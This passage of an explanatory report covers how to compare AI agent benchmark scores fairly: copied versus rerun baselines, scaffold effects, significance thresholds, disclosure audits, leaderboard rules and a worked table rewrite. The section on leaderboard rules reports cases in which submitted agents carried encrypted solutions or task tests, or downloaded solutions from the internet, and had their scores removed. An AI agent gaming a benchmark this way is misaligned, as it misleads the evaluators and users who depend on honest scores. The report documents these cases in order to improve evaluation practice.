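The table shows how large a lead must be to count as evidence when scores are near 50 percent, the author knows only the averages, and both scores come from one attempt per task.

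| Plausible gain for the baseline | 731 tasks | 500 tasks | 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical setups) | 5.1 | 6.2 | 14.7 |
| 4 points (same scaffold, different testers) | 9.1 | 10.2 | 18.7 |
| 16 points (different scaffolds) | 21.1 | 22.2 | 30.7 |

The 4-point limit is based on CAIS's runs in Codex CLI, where the largest offset was 3.7 points. The 16-point limit is close to the largest offset in Terminus-2 and to the median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst scaffolds for a model on the SWE-bench leaderboard. These figures come from a few models and don't guarantee that other gaps will stay within the limits. Opus 4.5, for example, gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved to Claude Code. If nothing is known about the setups, a limit below 5 points would be hard to defend, since Reuel and colleagues found disagreements of more than 5 points in about half of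 the cases where different organizations had reported the same metric.

Evidence about the particular baseline is better than a general limit. Anthropic's table for Claude Mythos Preview reports 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro from its own run and copies OpenAI's score of 57.7 percent for GPT-5.4, a lead of 20.1 points. Chance accounts for at most about 4.7 points at the usual significance level, so GPT-5.4 would have to gain more than 15 points in Anthropic's setup to put the lead in doubt. The general limit of 16 points is slightly more than that, so it would leave the lead unproven. But GPT-5.4 has three outside scores, from 50.5 to 59.1 percent, and the highest is only 1.4 points above OpenAI's. A gain of 15 points is therefore unlikely, and Mythos Preview's lead is good evidence.

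The gap is better evidence about scores than about coding ability, because a setup that lets agents look up answers could have helped Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.4. In Jain's runs on the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.4 gained only 3.8 points from such a setup, while Opus 4.8 gained 9.1.

By contrast, GPT-5.4's 4.3-point lead over Opus 4.6 in the same table would be too small to be significant even if the setups were identical.

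### When the direction of the bias is known

If a difference in setup can only have helped the baseline, an author doesn't need to know how large the effect was. The new agent's lead over the copied score then understates the true difference, and the author only has to rule out chance. For example, if a new agent gets one attempt per task and still beats a baseline's pass@4, the claim that it is better holds without correcting for the baseline's extra attempts.

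Several common differences affect a score in a clear direction. Allowing more attempts, with credit for any success, can only raise a score. A higher step limit does the same, apart from chance, if the agent doesn't know its limit. A grader that accepts everything the old one did and more can't lower a score. When every known difference favors the baseline, the new system's lead is conservative. When some favor the baseline and others the new system, the author has to estimate the size of each effect. For instance, a baseline with maximum reasoning effort but only 50 steps could have had a net advantage or disadvantage.

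The same reasoning works in reverse when the new system had the better setup. If it still scores lower, that is strong evidence that it is no better than the baseline, whereas a higher score proves little.

Developers' own scores are often treated as favorable to their systems. OpenAI reports the maximum score at any reasoning effort, and *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes a more extreme case. After first publishing its announcement, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of the hacking benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. It later considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. If an author's system beats 11.5 percent at an ordinary setting, the result is conservative. The date of copying also matters, because a comparison with the earlier 5.5 percent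 wouldn't be conservative in the same way.

Evidence that developers' scores are generally higher is mixed. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of scores and found developers' figures 5.0 points above outside testers' on average (95 percent interval 3.5 to 6.6). According to SPAR Research's *How We Built This*, language models helped match the names and judge whether the tests were comparable, and an internal audit found 27 problems with the method. That page also gives a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which contradicts the 5.0. Epoch AI found much smaller differences on GPQA Diamond.

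Even if the average gap between copied scores and reruns were known reliably, the gap for a particular baseline could still go the other way. For example, an author who assumed that Anthropic's score for Opus 4.6 was too high would have made the model look weaker than it did in CAIS's rerun.

An author who has both a published score and a rerun can cautiously compare the new system with the higher of the two. On SWE-bench Pro, that would mean 57.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 56.7 percent for Opus 4.6. This protects against both a badly configured rerun and an unfavorable original setup. It also slightly favors the baseline, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to overestimate performance. If the two setups are equally good, this bias averages about 1 point on 731 tasks.

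### Whether most published gains would be left unproven

One objection is that few published improvements would pass such tests, and that the field would have to disregard most of its evidence of progress if a lead over a baseline from a different scaffold had to exceed 20 points. Authors often report gains of 2 or 3 points, and copied baselines are common. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, and only 8 reran their comparison models in one setup.

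This objection is partly right. A limit of 16 points is too pessimistic for many comparisons, and applying it to every table would treat careful and careless ones alike. The limit comes partly from rankings that include old and poorly developed scaffolds, while Liu and Han found average differences of at most 1.5 points between three mature ones. Authors who can show that both setups used mature scaffolds can defend a much lower limit.

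But many small gains would remain unproven even if the setup problem were removed. The SWE-bench submissions all had the same tasks and grader, and anyone can download their per-task results, but paired tests could not distinguish any two adjacent entries in the top thirty. Gilda and Gilda argue that calling a system "state of the art" implies that it clearly outperforms the alternatives on most tasks, while a slightly higher average shows only that it has the top average rank. An author can always make the narrower claim that the new system's score is higher than any published one, without knowing how the setups differ.

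Kotawala stresses that a comparison with too little data to resolve a gap does not show that two models are equal, so an unproven gain may still be real. Someone choosing between two agents that cost the same should usually pick the one with the higher score, unless there is reason to think its setup was more favorable. They can act on a best guess, but a published claim of superiority needs enough evidence to convince a skeptic.

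Small gains can also add up to strong evidence. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, far more than any threshold in the table above, although few of the individual gains would have passed the relevant threshold. Faults in the benchmark make it harder to judge how much coding ability improved, but chance and scaffold changes are unlikely to explain all of the rise.

Consistent small leads on many benchmarks are less convincing in a mixed table. If two agents were equally good, one of them would lead on at least nine of ten independent benchmarks only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a setup difference is still possible. Running the new system with a better scaffold or more reasoning effort than the baselines had would produce the same pattern, and adding more benchmarks with copied scores would only repeat the bias.

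## Reporting rules and shared reruns

A reader needs a record of both setups to estimate a setup difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points for what appeared to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed versions in the meantime.

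### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

In May 2026 Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose about their tests. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, OSWorld and GAIA, and four introduced older tests of single answers, such as the knowledge test MMLU. They scored each paper in five fields, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

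| Field | What a paper has to state | Mean, agent papers | Mean, older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, task list and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact environment | 0.44 | Not scored |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling settings, attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | How many failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
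| All fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, so readers can't tell whether a score came from a single attempt or an expensive search through many. None identified its environment by a container digest either, so someone following the same instructions a year later may get different software.

The gap between the two groups is less clear than the averages suggest. Removing the scaffold field would lower the agent papers' average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36, according to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own table, although they think the field pulls that average down. The cost field favors the older papers. The paper on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for reporting the computing power and emissions of training, while the SWE-bench paper reported its training time and got zero. Without the cost field, the averages would be 0.47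 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the older ones, so most of the gap would remain.

One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, and a second auditor could reasonably have scored several of them differently. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor used only the abstract and the project's code page. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not the later papers that use those benchmarks to compare agents. SWE-bench scored 0.20 partly because its paper is older than most coding scaffolds. The results therefore can't show how well today's comparison tables document their baselines.

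Every zero in the audit came from an omission, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements. They conclude that software should write the record automatically at the end of each run, since reviewers can't easily notice what an author left out. They published patches of about 30 lines that add this feature to two open-source agent programs. A leaderboard could then show the record next to each score and group entries that share a benchmark and scaffold, without running any models itself.

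### What each proposal makes visible

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a Harness Card, a form that describes the scaffold in seven layers. For each layer, the last column gives an example of a difference it would reveal.

| Layer | What the author discloses | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its internet and file access, and its time and step limits | 50 turns or 250 turns |
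| Tool | The tools, their descriptions and the form of error messages | A command line alone, or separate tools for searching and editing |
| Context | How much text the model receives, and how the scaffold shortens, retrieves or stores the rest | Summarizing old steps, or stopping when the window is full |
| Scheduling | The agent loop, the stopping rule and any retries | Retrying a failed call, or ending the run |
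| Observability | The logs, and whether outsiders can examine failures | Full logs, or only a final score |
| Verification | Any checks on the work before the agent submits it | A self-check at every step, or none |
| Governance | Permissions, and the actions that a person must approve | A list of allowed commands, or no restrictions |

The card doesn't cover who ran the test, when they ran it, or the model's sampling settings and reasoning effort, so those have to come from another record. If two completed cards differ in a dozen places, a reader won't know which differences affected the score.

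For that, Zhang and colleagues propose a small experiment. An evaluator runs at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, environment, grader, model settings and stopping rules. Let A₁ and B₁ be the scores of models A and B in the first scaffold, and A₂ and B₂ their scores in the second. The interaction is

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

If the interaction is near zero, the gap between the models doesn't depend much on which of the two scaffolds they share. In CAIS's reruns of SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4 nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and by 2.6 in Codex CLI, an interaction of 10.5 points. With 731 tasks and only the four average scores to work from, chance could explain an interaction of about 7.2 points, so the size of the lead does depend on the scaffold.

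The experiment need not be expensive. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, and the final runs cost about $216. Of that, $91 went to the four combinations of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 with the minimal and full scaffolds. But 100 tasks are too few to detect a moderate interaction, and the newest models cost far more to run.

An author could also make a result look robust by choosing two nearly identical scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the scaffolds to differ in a way that should affect how the agent manages its memory, notices errors or recovers from them. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are.

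The third proposal, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with copied scores. It presents a common format for evaluation results and a public database that uses it. The `source_type` field records whether a score came from an actual run or was collected from a paper or leaderboard, and the `evaluator_relationship` field identifies who ran the test. Together, these fields distinguish the kinds of score that a mixed table usually contains.

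| Score | `source_type` | `evaluator_relationship` |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline that the contributors ran themselves | `evaluation_run` | `self` |
| A score copied from the developer's announcement | `documentation` | `first_party` |
| A score copied from an independent tester's leaderboard | `documentation` | `third_party` |

Other fields hold the model's provider, the sampling settings and the meaning of the metric. For agents, the record can also include the tools and the environment. Most of these fields are empty. On average across the 31 reporting formats in the database, the model's name appears in 100 percent of records, but the platform that served it appears in only 27 percent and the temperature in only 23 percent. When every record is counted equally, the platform is missing or unknown in 98 percent.

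Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. They leave unknown settings blank so that nobody mistakes them for defaults. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both scores. For example, it lists MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an older model.

Contributors can also attach the model's output for each question, which sometimes reveals why two average scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 single-answer tests and compared the results with the official records. The outputs showed that on one test, the two runs had used different questions even though they followed the same recipe. On another, a model's official answers were blank and had all scored zero.

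### Rules that leaderboards enforce

Terminal-Bench has some of the strictest entry rules, partly because earlier entrants broke looser ones. In September 2025, a submission from OpenBlock Labs appeared to take first place, but it had changed the time limits. Terminal-Bench (2025) compared this to giving one student more time in an exam. It said it believed the company had acted in good faith, but OpenBlock Labs still had to resubmit.

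More serious cases followed. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that OpenBlock's agent contained encrypted solutions, for which the company apologized. A QuantFlow agent came with the tests for each task, which QuantFlow called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both entries. It also changed the scores to zero for several attempts in which a ForgeCode agent had downloaded solutions from the internet into its notes. Entrants to version 2.0 must now submit a full log of every successful attempt, and an AI judge searches the logs for cheating.

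Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* lists the conditions for version 2.1. Entrants must attempt each task at least five times, using the correct version of the task and the standard time and resource limits. They can't delete a run once it belongs to a submission, and the run becomes public so that reviewers can inspect it. The description entrants write has fields for the agent and the model, but none for the reasoning effort or the agent's version, so readers have to look for those in the run's configuration.

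The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests for its main leaderboard itself. Under its policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, the foundation reports scores from its two scaffolds separately, labels them, and publishes replays of each game. A second leaderboard accepts scores from anyone after a light review. Entrants may display the foundation's badge only next to scores it has verified, and the foundation can remove results or ban entrants who break the rules.

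On SWE-bench's full leaderboard, most teams run the tests themselves. SWE-rebench, a related benchmark project, warns that this leaves no independent check and that a team could report its best of several attempts as pass@1. For its own runs with mini-SWE-agent, SWE-bench lists the scaffold's release number. Scores from releases 1 and 2 may not be comparable, because release 1 read commands from the model's text and set the temperature to zero where possible, while release 2 uses tool calls and leaves the temperature unset.

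Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, requires much less. According to its *Evaluation Results*, contributors must give only the benchmark, the task and the score. The source, the date and notes on the setup are optional. If there is no date, the site uses the upload date, so a score from March that someone copies in October can look like an October result. Anyone can add a score to a model's page, but the model's owner can hide it, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. The guide also describes a tool that links a score on Hugging Face to its full record in Every Eval Ever. The tool supports four benchmarks so far, none of which tests agents.

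Several of these projects call results "verified", but the term's meaning varies. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's SWE-bench page, it means the leaderboard's team reproduced the result. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, it means only that the result came from an organization's own account.

| Where the word appears | What it means |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | People checked the tasks |
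| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The leaderboard's team reproduced the result |
| ARC Prize | The foundation ran or reproduced the test |
| Hugging Face | The test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service |
| Evaluation Cards | The organization submitted the result from its own account |

A developer-reported score can therefore get the checkmark on Evaluation Cards without anyone rerunning the test. An author who copies a "verified" score should check what "verified" means on the site it came from.

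### Which rules are binding

Official guidance on testing is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on its draft, NIST AI 800-2. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators, covers neither agent tests nor the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents.

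Academic conferences have their own forms, such as the ML Reproducibility Checklist. According to Moghadasi and Ghaderi, it asks about training details such as random seeds, hyperparameter searches, and hardware. These questions only partly cover an agent test, and the answers don't show whether a baseline score was rerun or copied.

A benchmark's owner can use trademarks to enforce rules beyond its own website. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, controls the names of its benchmarks this way. Under its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a result on its speed benchmark is unverified unless the company submitted the product for review. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results on its safety benchmark.

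| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 entry conditions | Binding for leaderboard entries |
| ARC Prize testing policy | Binding for verified scores and use of the badge |
| Hugging Face's required fields | Binding for posted results, but few |
| MLCommons' terms | Binding for anyone who uses the benchmarks' names |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft |
| Citing the exact Terminal-Bench version in model cards | Recommendation |
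| Every Eval Ever | Voluntary, with a format check on submitted records |
| Harness Card and two-by-two design | Proposals |

Most of the binding rules apply to the leaderboard where a score first appears, not to a paper or announcement that copies the score later. A company can follow every entry condition of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then print its result beside a competitor's score from another scaffold, without labeling either one.

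Banning all unofficial results would solve that problem, but it would also stop researchers from publishing reruns that contradict an official score. CAIS could not have published its SWE-bench Pro results under such a rule. Requiring researchers to label unofficial scores would keep those reruns available and still let readers see where each number came from.

### Reruns by an outside body

The main alternative to better labels is for one outside organization to run every system. It can use the same tasks, grader, limits and test dates for all of them, which removes most setup differences. It also has less reason than a competitor to neglect a baseline.

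Shared reruns can measure more than success rates. In the Terminal-Bench team's results for version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had success rates 0.6 points apart, but Sol cost about 40 percent less and used about half as many tokens. A table of copied scores would have shown only the gap in success rates. The team still depended on the developers' software, and it had to leave Grok 4.5 out of the cost comparison because of a problem with how the scaffold reported costs.

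Reruns are expensive, so teams can save money by sharing them. If ten teams each rerun the same five baselines, they pay for 50 evaluations, while one organization could run the five once and publish the results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the scores stored in Every Eval Ever could cost up to $370,000, excluding agent tests.

Shared reruns still need funding, and AI companies are an obvious source. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the sponsors of Terminal-Bench 3.0. The ARC Prize Foundation also accepts money and free model access from AI companies. It discloses these donations, gives donors no say over tests or publication dates, and requires staff with a personal interest in a company to stay out of decisions about it. These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the foundation still depends partly on the companies it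 tests.

One shared scaffold can suit some models better than others, as the CAIS reruns show. Zhang and colleagues also object that requiring a single scaffold would hide the gains from better ones, and they doubt that companies would accept the requirement, since companies compete on their scaffolds.

To compare models, an outside organization can run each one in two or more shared scaffolds and publish all the scores. To compare complete agent systems, it can run each in its developer's scaffold with the same tasks and limits. Both cost more than a single run, but they are much better than leaving readers to guess how the scaffold affected the result.

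Outsiders can't test every system. For commercial models, the ARC Prize Foundation requires a public interface from a company with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, so that the company has a reason to build models that are useful beyond the benchmark, but this excludes small companies. The foundation also requires providers not to keep its hidden tasks, and some providers may refuse. Outsiders can't rerun systems such as Google's internal version of Antigravity unless the developer gives them access. For systems that can't be rerun, a clearly labeled copied score is usually better than an empty cell.

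Developers publish comparison tables on launch day, often before outside evaluators have results. The ARC Prize Foundation promises results for a previously unreleased model within 30 days of its public release. Benchmarks change quickly, so a month's delay can matter. Authors who can't wait can publish a copied score, label it as copied, and replace it when the outside score appears.

A mistake in a shared rerun can also reach every table that uses the score. For example, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first score for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench was low largely because of the scaffold the leaderboard chose. An outside organization therefore needs to publish its logs, so that others can find such problems, and keep a record of its corrections.

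Shared reruns are the best available remedy for comparisons of public models if the operator uses more than one scaffold. They can't replace all copied scores, so authors also need a way to present the rest fairly.

### Rewriting a mixed table

In this invented example, a team built an agent called Nova and tested it on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The team's draft paper has this table.

| System | Tasks solved (%) |
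|---|---|
| **Nova (ours)** | **64.0** |
| Agent P | 61.0 |
| Agent Q | 58.4 |
| Agent R | 55.0 |

The team writes that Nova "outperforms all existing agents by at least 3 points". It ran Nova and Agent R itself, but copied Agent P's score from the developer's announcement and Agent Q's from a leaderboard. The table doesn't show which scores were copied.

The team starts repairing the table by looking up the conditions under which the two copied scores were measured. It then reruns Agent P, the closest competitor, as an anchor. Each system runs in its own scaffold because the team is comparing complete agent systems. The new table groups the scores by test configuration.

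| Group | System | Score and 95% margin | Origin and date | Benchmark version | Step limit | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nova | 64.0 ± 4.2 | Own run, November 2026 | 1.1 | 200 | 1 |
| A | Agent P (anchor run) | 62.6 ± 4.2 | Own run, November 2026 | 1.1 | 200 | 1 |
| A | Agent R | 55.0 ± 4.4 | Own run, November 2026 | 1.1 | 200 | 1 |
| B | Agent P | 61.0 ± 4.3 | Copied from its developer, July 2026 | 1.1 | Not stated | 1 |
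| C | Agent Q | 58.4 ± 4.3 | Copied from a leaderboard, March 2026 | 1.0 | 50 | 1 |

The team has per-task results for group A, so it can make paired comparisons there. Nova solved 41 tasks that P failed, and P solved 34 that Nova failed, so Nova leads by 7 tasks, or 1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.0 to 4.8. Against Agent R, the counts are 80 and 35, so Nova leads by 9.0 points, with an interval from 4.9 to 13.1. Only the lead over R is statistically significant.

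The anchor run cut the lead over P from 3.0 points to 1.4, because P scored 1.6 points higher in the team's setup than in its developer's. That difference could easily be chance, and the two setups seem to agree roughly for P. This is little evidence about Q, whose score comes from a different source that used an older version of the benchmark and a much lower step limit. Q might score higher or lower in group A.

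The team can now replace its original claim with a narrower one: "With a 200-step limit and one attempt per task, Nova scored 9.0 points higher than Agent R. Its 1.4-point lead over Agent P could be due to chance. We did not test Agent Q under these conditions."

| Step | Problem it solves |
|---|---|
| Mark the origin and date of each score | Copied scores look like own runs, and old scores look current |
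| Group rows by configuration | Readers subtract scores from different tests |
| State the limits and attempts | One system may have had more chances to succeed |
| Add intervals | A lucky run looks like a better system |
| Add an anchor run | Nobody knows how far the copied score would move in the team's setup |
| Remove bold type across groups | The table declares a winner among scores that aren't comparable |
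| Narrow the claim | The text promises more than the runs can support |

Bold type could still mark the best score within a group, but it would be misleading here because Nova's lead over P could be due to chance. The team should also publish a description of each scaffold and the per-task results, so that another author can make a paired comparison with Nova without rerunning it.

Most of these steps take time but no money. The anchor run takes 500 attempts, which would cost about $920 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt. A team that can't afford it can still take the other steps but has to drop the claim about P. For a team that can pay for only one anchor, the closest competitor is usually the best choice, because the team's claim to first place depends on that comparison.

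### Incentives and favorable setups

Developers know their configurations best, but Reuel and colleagues found that they often disclose the least. One reason is that a company may not want its rivals to learn about the prompts, memory and error recovery it spent months developing.

Disclosure can also weaken a headline result, since mentioning extra attempts or a higher reasoning effort gives readers a reason to discount the score. A developer who leaves those details out is usually not penalized. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suspect that academic authors similarly leave out costs because the figures would make their results look expensive. They note that company reports tend to include costs more often, so companies don't disclose less in every respect.

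Even full disclosure doesn't stop a developer from choosing a favorable setup. Suppose a developer tries five equally good configurations and publishes only the best result. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues typically found on SWE-bench Verified, the best of the five will on average score about 1.7 points above the true mean through luck alone. With 20 configurations, the advantage is about 2.8 points. Readers wouldn't know about the other configurations even if the developer described the winning one perfectly. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that disclosure would prevent this kind of selection.

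Authors can remove the luck by rerunning the chosen configuration and reporting only the new result. They can also state how many configurations they tried, or publish their plan before the test, as Starace did for GAIA. These steps don't remove the advantage of tuning a scaffold to the benchmark's public tasks. To do that, a tester needs tasks the developer hasn't seen. The ARC Prize Foundation uses such tasks to check some open-source entries, and accepts an ARC-AGI-3 score only if the results on public and hidden tasks are within 15 points. That limit would catch extreme tuning but miss moderate tuning.

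Leaderboards can require more of developers than journals or standards bodies can, because developers want to be ranked. Terminal-Bench can require public logs for entry and exclude any developer who refuses. But that developer can still publish the score in its own announcement, and other authors will copy it from there.
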